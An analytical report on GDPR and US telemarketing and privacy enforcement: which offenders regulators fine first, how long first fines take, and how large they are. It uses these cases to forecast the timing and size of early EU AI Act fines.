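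In each of these countries, the authority could quickly establish the central fact: what a camera filmed, how many accounts existed, how a company stored passwords or how many people it had not contacted. The same was true of Hungary's first fine, HUF 1 million (roughly €3,000), which followed a complaint from a man who wanted a copy of a recording of himself at a company's reception desk (Daily News Hungary's *First GDPR violation fine imposed in Hungary*).

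### Which provisions authorities enforced

Individual cases can mislead, so several researchers have studied many cases together. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020) uses 294 decisions from a law firm's online archive, about 73% of the archive's contents on 24 September 2020. It records which articles each decision cited and uses regressions to explain the size of the fines.

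Sixty-seven percent of the decisions cited Article 5 (GDPR's general principles), Article 6 (the legal grounds for using data), or both. Article 32 (security) was the third most cited. Article 13 (the duty to inform people when collecting their data) had 31 references, and Article 15 (the right of access) had 22.

Regulators cite Articles 5 and 6 most often, but this reveals little about what they look for, because both articles are broad enough to cover a badly placed camera as well as an advertising network. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that Presthus and Sønslien instead sorted 277 sanctions by type of breach. The most common reason was again the lack of a legal basis, followed by third-party access and tracking, people's rights over their data, and then security.

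Article 22 of the GDPR, the article that matters most for AI, restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a computer makes alone, such as an automatic loan refusal. In more than two years of enforcement, none of the 294 decisions cited it. Ruohonen and Hjerppe link this to differing legal interpretations across Europe. Another likely reason is that rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision, so they don't know they have anything to complain about. It's also possible that few companies were making such decisions without a human involved. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

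Ruohonen and Hjerppe found that the offender's sector did not significantly affect the size of the fine, while the country and the year did. The GDPR articles cited in a decision explained 14% of the variation in fines, and adding country, year and sector raised this to 51%. But the sector categories were crude, with banks, shops and landlords all counted as "private sector", so authorities may still have treated them differently.

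Li and colleagues repeat the claim that simple models can predict fines with an average error of under ten euros. That can't be right, because the fines ranged from hundreds of euros to millions. The original regressions used the logarithm of each fine, and the prediction errors are almost certainly on the same scale. An error of 2 on that scale means the prediction is off by a factor of about seven.

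### Sectors and countries in the 2026 data

The law firm CMS maintains the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the most widely used list of fines. By 1 March 2026 it contained 3,062 fines, and the 2,685 with complete information totaled €6.11 billion, according to CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026). The number of fines in the table comes from the tracker's *Betting place* entry and others like it, and the description of each sector comes from CMS.

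| Sector | Fines listed | Usual reason | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and commerce | 599 | Online tracking, no legal basis | Very uneven; one fine of €150m for tracking without consent |
| Individuals and private associations | 351 | Cameras | Mostly small |
| Health care | 270 | Weak security, often exposed by a cyberattack | Up to several million euros |
| Hotels and restaurants | 100 | Cameras | Mostly moderate |

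Total fines are far higher in media, telecoms and broadcasting, the category in which CMS puts most of the large platforms, than in any of these sectors. They come to €4.97 billion (Solicitors Journal's *GDPR fines surge as France, U.K. lead*), or about four-fifths of the value of all fines.

The same contrast appears between countries. Spain leads in the number of fines for the seventh year running, with 1,060 by Solicitors Journal's count, ahead of Italy, Romania and Poland. Ireland imposed nine of the ten largest fines.

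Spain's data protection authority has been moving away from video surveillance cases. These fell slightly in 2025, while fines connected with data breaches reached €19.8 million, 40% of the total (teiss' *Spanish data watchdog imposed 20 million in data breach fines in 2025*). The highest fines that year went to airport management and retail companies, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Spain* (2026). CMS sees the same shift across Europe, where authorities are using cyberattacks as an occasion to examine a company's security as a whole.

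These rankings are a rough guide at best, because the tracker covers only fines that were made public. Authorities imposed 2,161 fines in 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*, which draws on the EDPB's annual report. The tracker added 440 fines in the year to March 2026, so it probably includes about one in five. GRC Report also lists Germany as imposing the most fines in 2025, with 499. Spain may therefore lead the tracker as much because it routinely publishes its decisions as because it fines often.

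The tracker lists only seven fines for Portugal and 38 for Austria, although Austria issued 11 in the first year. After the hospital case, Portugal's authority issued three fines against private organisations without naming them, according to Andersen.

The tracker's dates are also unreliable. It dates the Austrian café's fine to 9 December 2018, apparently because someone read 12/09, meaning 12 September, in the American order. It dates the Portuguese fine to 17 July (GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Public Hospital* entry), the month of the inspection, although Sharma puts the fine in October. Anyone using these dates to find the first GDPR fine would pick Portugal's instead of Austria's.

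The ranking by value is more reliable, since a fine of €100 million rarely stays secret. The mix of small cases is much less certain. If German authorities fine different kinds of offenders than Spanish authorities do, the tracker would mostly not show the difference.

### The first telemarketing defendants

US telemarketing law helps test whether these patterns are specific to Europe. The National Do Not Call Registry made violations unusually easy to prove, because investigators can compare a company's call records with the registry by computer, and each match is a violation unless an exemption applies.

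Some of the first companies targeted were well known. In November 2003 the FCC proposed to fine AT&T $780,000 for 78 calls to 29 people who had asked the company itself to stop calling. Columbia House, a mail-order music and video club, paid $300,000 in 2005 to settle FTC charges that it had called former members who were on the Do Not Call registry. In December 2005 the satellite broadcaster DirecTV agreed to pay about $5.3 million, then the largest civil penalty the FTC had obtained in a consumer-protection case.

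Other defendants were businesses that the FTC would probably have pursued without the Do Not Call registry. One of the agency's first registry cases, in 2004, was against National Consumer Council, a California debt-relief operation that presented itself as a nonprofit. The FTC mainly alleged that it deceived people in debt, and added a charge for calling numbers on the registry.

The FTC treated the two kinds of defendant differently. Columbia House and DirecTV negotiated a payment, promised to follow the rules and stayed in business. The FTC obtained an emergency court order against National Consumer Council that froze the operation's assets and put a receiver in charge. The difference makes sense because a well-known company has a reputation to protect and will still be there next year, while a fraudulent seller may move its money as soon as it hears of an investigation.

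The DirecTV case also shows why regulators pursue well-known companies even when outside firms make the calls. The FTC sued both DirecTV and several of the telemarketing firms it used. DirecTV had the money and decided which firms to hire, so a penalty against it could change the behaviour of many callers.

### A selection rule and the cases that break it

Most of these cases fit the rule that a breach draws an early penalty if it is easy to prove and something also brings it to the regulator's attention, such as visible harm, a well-known company or vulnerable victims. The café and Knuddels had visible breaches, AT&T and DirecTV were well known, the Portuguese hospital dealt with patients, and National Consumer Council dealt with people in debt.

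The rule doesn't explain the Bisnode Polska case well. Few people had heard of the company, most of the business owners in its database didn't know they were there, and business owners are not an obviously vulnerable group. The authority found the breach because it went looking. The breach was easy to prove, though, because the company openly defended its decision not to write to people. The company also did nothing to stop the breach, which the authority counted against it.

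France provides more exceptions. Its authority adopted 49 formal orders in 2018, including five against insurers and four against companies that target advertising through mobile apps. Hardly any phone user could have named those advertising companies or seen what they did with location data. But Fennessy reports that most organisations complied with their orders, and the authority issued only ten monetary penalties that year. The rule therefore predicts who is fined better than who is investigated, because regulators do inspect obscure companies with hidden practices, but those that cooperate can often avoid a penalty.

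The large platform cases also break the rule, because they are hard to prove. The facts may be public, as with a consent screen that anyone can open, but the legal question can take years to settle. Regulators accept the difficulty and delay when the company is well known and has hundreds of millions of users.

The Portuguese hospital case requires a smaller correction, because doctors could see the surplus accounts even though patients could not. Harm only has to be visible to someone with a reason to report it, often an employee.

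This evidence is biased because it consists almost entirely of cases that ended in a penalty. Many shops must have had badly placed cameras in 2018 without hearing from a regulator. The rule narrows down the kind of offender that regulators will choose, but it doesn't help predict which individual company they will pick.

### The AI sectors that fit the rule

Consumer chatbots best fit the pattern of early enforcement. Anyone can check whether a chatbot identifies itself as AI by opening it and taking a screenshot, so a shop's unlabelled customer-service bot is the closest AI equivalent of the betting café's camera. There could be many such cases, though most should end with the company adding a label. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, are more likely to bring serious penalties because some of their users are children or in distress. CMS already lists Luka, which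 makes the companion chatbot Replika, among the GDPR cases that show scrutiny of AI services.

Synthetic images come next, especially "nudification" apps, which became illegal in the EU on 2 December 2026. An investigator can prove the breach by using the app, and the victims are identifiable people with strong reason to complain. Like fraudulent telemarketers, many of the operators will be small and hard to find, so regulators may target the better-known app stores and platforms that carry the apps.

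Facial recognition and other biometric systems are a strong third candidate, especially in workplaces, schools and airports. The AI Act bans most software that infers emotions at work or in education. Staff can see such software in use, and unions can report it, as the Portuguese doctors did. CMS reports that employee complaints often start GDPR investigations.

The AI Office's first formal cases against providers of general-purpose models will probably target the best-known companies for omitting something the AI Act requires, such as a published summary of their training data. Regulators can establish in minutes that a summary doesn't exist, but showing that a risk assessment was inadequate might take years. Likewise, in California, a developer that publishes no safety plan is an easier target than one that publishes a poor plan.

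In the United States, sellers who make exaggerated AI claims about business opportunities or health products are also likely to be early targets. These cases are easier to prove because, for example, the FTC can show that buyers never earned the income they were promised without having to know how the model works.

Regulators will probably be late to act against software that screens job applicants or sets credit terms, even though lawmakers wrote much of the AI Act with it in mind. The relevant EU rules don't apply until December 2027, and the early GDPR fines weren't based on Article 22, on automated decisions, which suggests that enforcement will start later still. The first cases are likely to be about missing notices, which are much easier to prove than biased decisions. California's privacy regulations, for instance, will require businesses to tell people before they use such software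 on them.

As a rough forecast, at least seven of the first ten published fines under the AI Act's prohibitions and transparency rules will probably concern chatbots, synthetic images or video, or biometric systems. Most of the ten will probably be against small or medium-sized organisations, with one or two large companies accounting for most of the total amount fined.

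## How long it takes to reach a first fine

Austria fined a betting café less than four months after GDPR began to apply. The US health department took more than five years to obtain any payment under its privacy rule for medical records. A forecast based on either law alone would have been badly wrong about the other, so it makes sense to base forecasts on several laws.

The table below covers seven laws, five of which this report has not yet described. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. The privacy rule under HIPAA, a US health insurance law, limits what hospitals, insurers and pharmacies may do with patients' records. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people see and delete the data a business holds on them and stop its sale. The EU's Digital Services Act sets duties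 for online platforms, such as removing illegal content and being open about advertising. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest digital companies treat rivals and users.

Each period runs from the date the regulator could first enforce the rule to the first fine or paid settlement under that rule, even if a court later annulled the penalty. A large fine here means at least one million euros or dollars.

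| Law | Enforceable from | First fine or paid settlement | Months | First large one | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | May 2018 | Sept 2018, Austrian betting café | 4 | Jan 2019, Google (€50m) | 8 |
| COPPA | Apr 2000 | Apr 2001, three website operators ($100,000 in total) | 12 | Sept 2006, Xanga ($1m) | 77 |
| Digital Markets Act | Mar 2024 | Apr 2025, Apple (€500m) and Meta (€200m) | 14 | The same | 14 |
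| Do Not Call Registry | Oct 2003 | 2004–05, first settlements | 11–17 | Dec 2005, DirecTV ($5.3m) | 26 |
| CCPA | July 2020 | Aug 2022, Sephora ($1.2m) | 26 | The same | 26 |
| Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Aug 2023 | Dec 2025, X (€120m) | 27 | The same | 27 |
| HIPAA privacy rule | Apr 2003 | July 2008, Providence Health ($100,000) | 63 | Feb 2009, CVS ($2.25m) | 70 |

The Do Not Call entry is a range because the time to a first fine depends on whether one counts the FCC's settlements or only the FTC's civil penalties.

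Some first fines came slowly because organizations had a chance to correct violations first. The health department preferred that hospitals and insurers correct problems voluntarily, and it received tens of thousands of complaints before Providence Health paid anything. In California, companies originally had 30 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notified them, and Sephora paid only after the attorney general said it had not fixed its violations in that time. COPPA penalties came quickly, but the FTC kept them small for years.

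GDPR had an advantage in reaching a first fine within four months, because about 30 national authorities (and more within Germany) could each have issued it. If each of 30 authorities had only a 5% chance of fining anybody in that time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The other six laws had one or two main enforcers at first, and the fastest of them took about a year to reach a first fine.

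### Google in France: eight months

The Google case was quick even for one handled by a single authority. EDPB's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019) republishes the account by the French data protection authority (CNIL). On 25 May 2018, the day GDPR began to apply, noyb complained that Google had no valid legal basis for using people's data to personalise advertising. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group acting for 10,000 people, filed a similar complaint three days later.

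On 1 June the CNIL sent both complaints to its counterparts in other countries to find out whether it was allowed to handle them. Google's European headquarters were in Ireland, so the Irish authority would normally have led the case. But a headquarters counts as a main establishment under GDPR only if it makes the decisions about how the company uses the data. The authorities concluded that Google's Irish office lacked the power to make those decisions for Android or the accounts people created while setting up a phone. The one-stop shop therefore didn't apply, and any national authority could act against Google by itself.

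In September 2018 the CNIL went through the steps a user takes to create a Google account on a new Android phone and read the documents the user would see. Some information took five or six clicks to reach. Personalised advertising was on by default, and users had to accept all of Google's uses of their data at once to create an account. On 21 January 2019 the CNIL's sanctions committee fined Google €50 million for inadequate information and invalid consent.

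The CNIL fined Google just under eight months after the first complaint. The evidence was on a screen that anyone could open, and the CNIL didn't need other authorities to approve its decision. Campaign groups had also prepared their complaints in advance, so the case began as soon as the law took effect. As noyb (2019) pointed out, the CNIL was about to lose its ability to act alone, because Google was moving responsibility for its European operations to Ireland the day after the fine.

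### Facebook in Ireland: four and a half years

On the same day as its Google complaint, noyb filed complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp with authorities in other countries. Those companies did have their main establishment in Ireland, so the complaints were passed to the Irish Data Protection Commission and went through the whole one-stop-shop procedure.

Under that procedure, the lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", for example that the draft overlooks a breach or that the fine is too low. The lead can revise its draft to satisfy them. If it disagrees with an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which has one month, or two if the case is complex, to settle it by a two-thirds majority. If the Board can't reach that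 majority, it decides by simple majority within two more weeks. The lead must then base its final decision on the Board's binding decision.

The Irish authority opened its Facebook inquiry in August 2018 and circulated a draft decision in October 2021. The draft accepted Meta's contract argument for personalised advertising and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for poor transparency. Ten authorities objected, and the Board overruled Ireland in December 2022. Facebook's share of the €390 million fine announced in January 2023 was €210 million.

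The case took 55 months. Ireland worked on it largely alone for about 40 months before other authorities saw a draft. The objections, the Board's decision and the final drafting took another 15.

The Board had also told the Irish authority to investigate further, and the authority challenged that instruction in court. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025 and ordered the authority to pay the Board's legal costs (The Irish Times, *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board*, 2025).

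La Quadrature du Net also filed several complaints at once, in May 2018. They led to the Google fine after eight months, a Luxembourg fine against Amazon after 38 months and an Irish fine against LinkedIn after 77. The Data Protection Commission (2025) listed the LinkedIn fine, for €310 million, among its main results for 2024. All three cases involved advertising and came from the same group in the same week, so the authority and the procedure probably explain much of the difference in speed. The cases themselves may explain some of it, since the CNIL examined little more than one sign-up process in the Google case.

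Ireland fined one large platform, Twitter, sooner than this. The €450,000 fine came in December 2020, 31 months after GDPR took effect, for reporting a data breach late and documenting it badly. Those violations were easy to prove compared with an unlawful business model. Other authorities still objected to Ireland's draft decision, and the Board told Ireland to increase the fine.

### The Irish authority and its critics

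Most cross-border cases never become this contentious. According to the EDPB, lead authorities had issued 1,436 draft decisions and 990 final ones by 3 November 2023. The European Commission counts 289 objections, 101 of them from German authorities, but only nine binding decisions in the dispute procedure. That is fewer than one dispute for every 150 drafts. In all nine, the EDPB told the lead authority to change its draft. The disputes have been concentrated in the cases against the largest companies.

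*5 years* (2023), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign organisation, makes the best-known criticism of Ireland's enforcement. It calls Ireland "the bottleneck of enforcement" and calculates that the European Data Protection Board overruled 75% of the Irish authority's decisions in EU-wide cases, while only one other country had ever been overruled.

The 75% comes from only eight decisions, six of which the Board overruled. ICCL says the share would rise to 88% without three decisions from January 2023, but that would leave five decisions, and no whole number out of five equals 88%. The calculation also leaves out complaints that ended in a settlement. Ireland issued 382 of the 1,436 drafts in the EDPB's figures, more than any other country. Most of those drafts must have closed settled complaints, because ICCL found so few decisions that followed a full investigation.

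On Irish television, Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, rejected the report and didn't accept that other authorities had "overruled" her office. She said of the figure, "I'm not sure it is even a statistic", according to ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023). The figure was based on only eight cases, so it was reasonable to question its precision. But "overruled" fairly describes a procedure in which a majority can force an authority to change its decision.

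When the writer Cory Doctorow claimed that EU courts had overturned more than two-thirds of the Irish authority's rulings, a spokesman for the authority replied that they had not overturned any (The Irish Times, *Data protection commission defends record after crime haven broadside*, 2024). Doctorow had apparently confused the courts with the European Data Protection Board. The distinction matters because a slow decision that survives in court may achieve more than a quick one that is overturned.

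Critics also disagree with the authority about what to count. Max Schrems of noyb told an Irish parliamentary committee that Ireland expected to make six or seven decisions in a year in which it had 10,000 complaints, so 99.93% would go undecided, according to GRC World Forums. That figure treats complaints closed without a formal decision as if nobody had dealt with them. The three-month median for closed Irish complaints suggests otherwise, but it is a poor guide to the major cases, which are few and slow. noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* reports that, of the group's 800 or so complaints across Europe, 85.9% had no decision after five years of GDPR and more than 58% had been waiting for over 18 months. noyb picks difficult targets, so its cases are unusually slow, but they are also the cases most like an investigation of a large AI company.

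Ireland took just under ten years to reach a first decision on Meta's transfers of data to the United States, although noyb says it took more than ten. Schrems complained in June 2013, and the decision led to a €1.2 billion fine in May 2023. GDPR didn't apply for the first half of that time, and two references to the EU's highest court account for much of the rest. ICCL is right that Ireland at first proposed no fine, though Ireland's draft did order Meta to suspend the transfers.

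The criticism that Ireland was slow is convincing. The Board did also overrule most of Ireland's important decisions, but that explains less than half of the delay.

### New deadlines from 2027

The EU has since passed a regulation on GDPR procedure, published on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027. eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* says ordinary investigations are expected to conclude within 15 months. The text published by the Council of the European Union is less demanding, since the 15 months are for submitting a draft decision.

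The full timetable for a cross-border complaint is as follows:

- The authority that receives the complaint has six weeks to pass it on, and the presumed lead has another six weeks to confirm that it is responsible.
- Within three months of confirming, the lead sends the other authorities a summary of the main issues, so that they can disagree about the scope of the case before the investigation is finished.
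- The lead has 15 months from confirming to submit its draft decision. It can extend this once, by up to 12 months, if the case is complex. Simple cases have a limit of 12 months.
- If nobody objects to the draft, the lead must adopt the final decision within a month of the end of the objection period.

An ordinary case could therefore take about 18 months from complaint to draft, and a complex one about 30. The Facebook draft took 40 months. If authorities keep to the deadlines, the largest cases should become noticeably faster, but they would still be much slower than the Google case.

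Authorities may miss these deadlines. A late decision is still valid, although a court can take the delay into account when a complainant argues that the authority has failed to handle the complaint. If the lead authority misses even the extended deadline, another authority that had warned of an urgent need to act may take temporary measures in its own country. This gives Ireland a modest incentive to finish as lead authority.

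Legal deadlines may not ensure quick decisions. Austrian law already requires the data protection authority to decide within six months, yet cases often take three years or more, according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025).

The new deadlines will also take effect slowly, because they cover only complaints lodged and investigations opened from April 2027. Existing complaints will continue under the old rules. If someone filed a complaint about a chatbot on the first possible day, the draft would be due around September 2028 without an extension.

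### A forecast for general-purpose AI models

The AI Office won't face the delays of the one-stop shop, but central enforcement can still be slow. The Commission also enforces the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act against the largest companies by itself, and its first fines under them took 14 and 27 months respectively.

A forecaster can turn the seven laws' times to a first fine into probabilities by assuming what statisticians call exchangeability: before looking at the dates, there is no reason to expect the new law to be faster or slower than any of the old ones. If n old laws and one new law are ranked from fastest to slowest, the new law is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It will be no slower than the k-th fastest old law if it takes one of the first k places, which has a probability of k / (n + 1).

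For example, four of the seven laws had led to a fine by month 17. This gives a 4 / 8, or 50%, chance that the AI Office will fine a model provider by its own month 17 (January 2028).

That figure leaves out the four months since 2 August 2026, which have passed without a fine. The AI Act can therefore no longer reach its first fine faster than GDPR did. This rules out one of the eight places and leaves seven that are equally likely, so the probability becomes (k − 1) / n. For January 2028, it falls to 3 / 7, or 43%.

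After this adjustment, including GDPR makes no difference to the forecast, because the AI Act has already passed the four months GDPR took to reach a first fine. GDPR is a doubtful comparison because it has about 30 enforcers and the AI Act has one. But if a forecaster used only the other six laws, the formula would still give three out of seven for January 2028.

A bigger problem is that all seven laws in the table eventually led to a fine, because a law that never did has no date to list. Adding m laws without fines ranks them all last and changes the adjusted formula to (k − 1) / (n + m). The final column below shows the effect of adding three.

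| First AI Office fine by | Seven laws | After four months without a fine | With three laws that never led to a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 (month 17) | 4/8 = 50% | 3/7 = 43% | 3/10 = 30% |
| November 2028 (month 27) | 6/8 = 75% | 5/7 = 71% | 5/10 = 50% |
| November 2031 (month 63) | 7/8 = 88% | 6/7 = 86% | 6/10 = 60% |

Adding the three extra laws to the original seven reduces the forecast chance of a first fine most over the long term. The chance of no fine by November 2031 rises from 14% to 40%.

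Nobody has a complete list of laws that never led to a fine, so the number to add is a matter of judgement. Slovenia's enforcement of GDPR may be one example. Its authority had imposed no GDPR fines by late 2023, because the country had passed the necessary national law only that year, according to the EDPB. New York City's law on bias audits for hiring software may be another, since it led to no publicly reported fine in its first two years of enforcement. But a law that has not yet led to a fine may still do so. If this table had been compiled in 2007, it would have listed HIPAA among the laws that never led to a fine.

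Laws repealed before they took effect, such as Colorado's 2024 Act, don't belong in this calculation. The rules for general-purpose models are already enforceable, and the AI Office, unlike Slovenia's authority, doesn't need national legislation to impose a fine. The two kinds of failure are not equally likely here.

The column for large fines may suit the AI Office better, because most of the important model providers are large companies and a fine against one of them would probably exceed €1 million. It puts the first fine later, with a 25% chance by January 2028 and a 63% chance by November 2028. Four months without a fine don't change this forecast, because even the Google fine took eight months.

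The FTC enforces two of the seven laws and the Commission another two, so the seven are also not fully independent. If they counted as only four independent laws, the chance that the AI Act takes longer than all of them to reach a first fine would rise from one in eight to one in five, before any adjustment.

A second estimate uses the timeline of the Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act. The Commission sent its first formal request for information in October 2023, opened proceedings that December, published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X in December 2025, 26 months after the first request. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. At the same pace, a fine would follow in October 2028. The Apple and Meta cases under the Digital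 Markets Act took 13 months from the opening of proceedings to the fines, so a case that the AI Office opened in January 2027 could end in a fine by February 2028.

The first fine under the AI Act could come sooner because the AI Office can fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, which should be fairly easy to prove. A serious incident could also speed up a case, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) suggests that the Office may already face such pressure. But the Office prefers to settle problems through dialogue, which could delay a fine. The health department had a similar preference, and HIPAA took the longest of the laws in the table to reach a first fine.

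Based on this evidence, a reasonable forecast is a 30% chance that the AI Office fines a provider of a general-purpose model by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2031. A national authority could well impose a fine under the AI Act's prohibitions or transparency rules before the AI Office does, because many regulators can enforce those rules, as under GDPR, and any of them could be the first.

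## How large fines are and how many survive appeal

Authorities imposed €55,955,871 in fines in GDPR's first nine months, according to Hunton's *EDPB Releases Overview on the Implementation and Enforcement of the GDPR*. France's fine against Google accounted for €50 million of that, or 89%.

Fine amounts are still very uneven. The average fine in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker up to March 2026 was €2.28 million, according to CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026), but a typical fine is hundreds of times smaller. In July 2023, about 20% of the fines in the same tracker were €1,000 or less, another 20% were between €1,000 and €3,000, and a further 20% were between €3,000 and €10,000, according to Cremonini's *A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* (2023). The median was therefore between €3,000 and €10,000.

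The ten largest fines in the tracker add up to €4.21 billion, or 69% of the total. Amounts can also vary widely within one authority. Luxembourg's six fines in 2025 ranged from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026), but the same authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021.

The median is therefore the better guide to what the next fined company will pay. The average is more useful for estimating a year's total, but it depends mostly on whether a very large case finishes that year.

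### Why the official average is lower

The European Commission counted over 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion by late 2023. The average fine was about €629,000, just over a quarter of the tracker's average.

The main reason is that the tracker lacks most of the small fines. CMS notes that some countries publish fines of a few hundred euros, while others seem to publish only larger ones. Cremonini counted roughly 2,000 fines in the tracker in mid-2023, less than a third of the Commission's number a few months later. But those fines probably made up nearly all of the money. Dividing €4.2 billion by 2,000 gives an average of €2.1 million, so the missing small fines can explain almost all of the gap.

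Even the Commission's average is much higher than the fines most authorities impose, because Ireland and Luxembourg accounted for about €3.5 billion of the €4.2 billion. Without their fines, the average falls to just under €100,000. Liechtenstein had imposed three fines totalling €9,600.

The totals also need some care. CMS reports that its total rose by €487.6 million in the year to March 2026, even though TikTok alone was fined €530 million that year. CMS must have removed something large from the total, almost certainly the Amazon fine, which a court annulled in March. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) puts France's total at €1.1 billion but warns that French GDPR fines can't always be separated from others.

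### How an authority sets the amount

GDPR requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and Article 83 lists eleven factors for authorities to consider. Some concern the breach, such as how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how sensitive their data was. Others concern the company's behaviour, such as whether it acted intentionally or negligently, had broken the rules before, or reported the problem and cooperated. Authorities can also consider any profit from the breach. The cap is usually €20 million or 4% of turnover, and half that for lesser breaches such as reporting a data leak late.

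Article 83 doesn't give the factors any weights. The European Data Protection Board's fining guidelines, which it finalised in 2023, fill part of that gap with a procedure:

- The authority first decides which breaches belong together, because linked breaches share one cap.
- It grades their seriousness. A minor breach has a starting amount of up to 10% of the cap, a medium one 10% to 20%, and a serious one 20% to 100%.
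- It can then reduce the starting amount for smaller companies. For a company with a turnover of €2 million or less, the guidelines allow it to go down to between 0.2% and 0.4% of that amount.
- It raises or lowers the result for the company's behaviour, checks it against the cap, and considers whether the fine is proportionate and large enough to deter.

For example, a start-up with €2 million in turnover commits a breach of medium seriousness under the €20 million cap. The starting amount is €2 million to €4 million, and the reduction for size lowers it to between €4,000 and €16,000. The reduced amount is close to the typical fine in Cremonini's count, although authorities imposed most of those fines before the guidelines existed.

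For large companies, the cap depends on the whole corporate group's turnover in the financial year before the decision, so it can grow while a case is pending. The AI Act also uses the preceding year, and some AI companies' revenues are growing several-fold a year. If a model provider's turnover rose from €5 billion to €20 billion during an investigation, its 3% cap under the rules for general-purpose models would rise from €150 million to €600 million, and its 7% cap for prohibited practices from €350 million to €1.4 billion.

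The AI Act's factors for setting fines resemble GDPR's, but the Commission must also consider promises a model provider has made, including under the Act's code of practice. Signing the code could therefore reduce a later fine.

### Three GDPR fines applied to a model provider

One way to estimate a fine from the AI Office is to look at what share of the legal maximum authorities have imposed in large GDPR cases. For a model provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the AI Office's maximum would be €600 million.

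| Fine | Turnover in the preceding year | Legal maximum (4%) | Share of maximum used | Same share of €600m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, France, 2019: €50m | About €116bn | €4.6bn | 1.1% | About €6m |
| Meta, Ireland, 2023: €1.2bn | About €111bn | €4.4bn | 27% | About €160m |
| Uber, Netherlands, 2026: €825m | About €44.5bn | €1.78bn | 46% | About €280m |

Google's and Meta's turnover figures come from the companies' published results, converted at the average exchange rate for the year. Uber's comes from PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

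The Dutch authority fined Uber $966 million for letting software suspend drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without a human decision. The case rests on Article 22, the provision on automated decisions, which none of the early fines had cited. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it is the second-largest GDPR fine so far. Uber has appealed and says its policies include human review.

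An earlier Dutch fine against Uber was €290 million, about 21% of the maximum, based on the €34.5 billion turnover reported in Dutch News' *Uber hit with €290m fine for breaching EU data sharing rules* (2024). A fine at the same share of its maximum would cost the model provider €126 million.

The estimates range from €6 million to €280 million, depending on which case is used for comparison. In the Meta case, the European Data Protection Board told Ireland to start from at least 20% of the maximum because the breach was so serious. The Google fine came eight months after GDPR took effect, when authorities had no shared method for setting fines.

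The Commission's record is closer to the Google fine. Its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, where the cap is 10% of turnover, were about 1.4% of the maximum for Apple and 1.3% for Meta. Its €120 million fine against X under the Digital Services Act may be an exception. X doesn't publish its turnover, but it is much smaller than Apple or Meta, so the fine could be a much larger share of its cap.

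The AI Office's first fine will probably also be a small share of the cap, because a regulator enforcing an untested law has good reason to choose an amount that a court will accept. For a provider of this size, a reasonable forecast is a two-in-three chance of a fine below €50 million. The remaining third covers cases such as a serious incident that the company tried to conceal, where a fine of €100 million or more would be plausible.

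### Attempts to predict fines statistically

The factors in Article 83 leave a lot to judgement, but fines might still follow a pattern that a statistical model could learn. Ruohonen and Hjerppe tested this on 154 decisions in *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020), a precursor to their study of 294. They gave their models 49 yes-or-no variables covering the articles cited, the year, the country and the offender's sector. They also machine-translated the decisions into English and extracted 4,189 variables from the words. The models were trained on 80% of the decisions and used to predict the fines in the other 20%.

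The best models had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 on the logarithm of the fine, so a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about four. For example, if a model predicted €10,000, the actual fine could easily be €2,500 or €40,000. Adding the text of the decisions made the predictions slightly worse.

Ruohonen and Hjerppe call this performance "generally decent", which seems generous. Most of the fines were between about €400 and €163,000, or 6 to 12 on the logarithmic scale. If they were spread evenly over that range, always guessing the midpoint of 9 (about €8,100) would give an average error of 1.5 without any information about the case. The real fines weren't spread evenly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models added little.

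The models did worst on large fines, the kind that matters most for AI companies. They severely underestimated the one €5 million fine in the test set. The paper reports a shortfall of just over €246,000, but that is only 5% of the fine, so the figure is probably a mistake.

The paper also understates one of its more useful results, the larger fines in decisions that cite Article 32, on security. It reports the coefficient of 1.52 for these decisions as a 1.5% increase. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the fine, the coefficient actually means fines about 4.6 times as high, with the other cited articles held constant. It can't show whether security failures caused the difference or just occurred at bigger companies.

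### The Amazon annulment

Even a correctly predicted fine may not survive appeal. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 for targeting advertising without a valid legal basis. A lower court upheld the decision in March 2025. On 12 March 2026, the Administrative Court agreed that Amazon had broken the law but annulled the fine and sent the case back.

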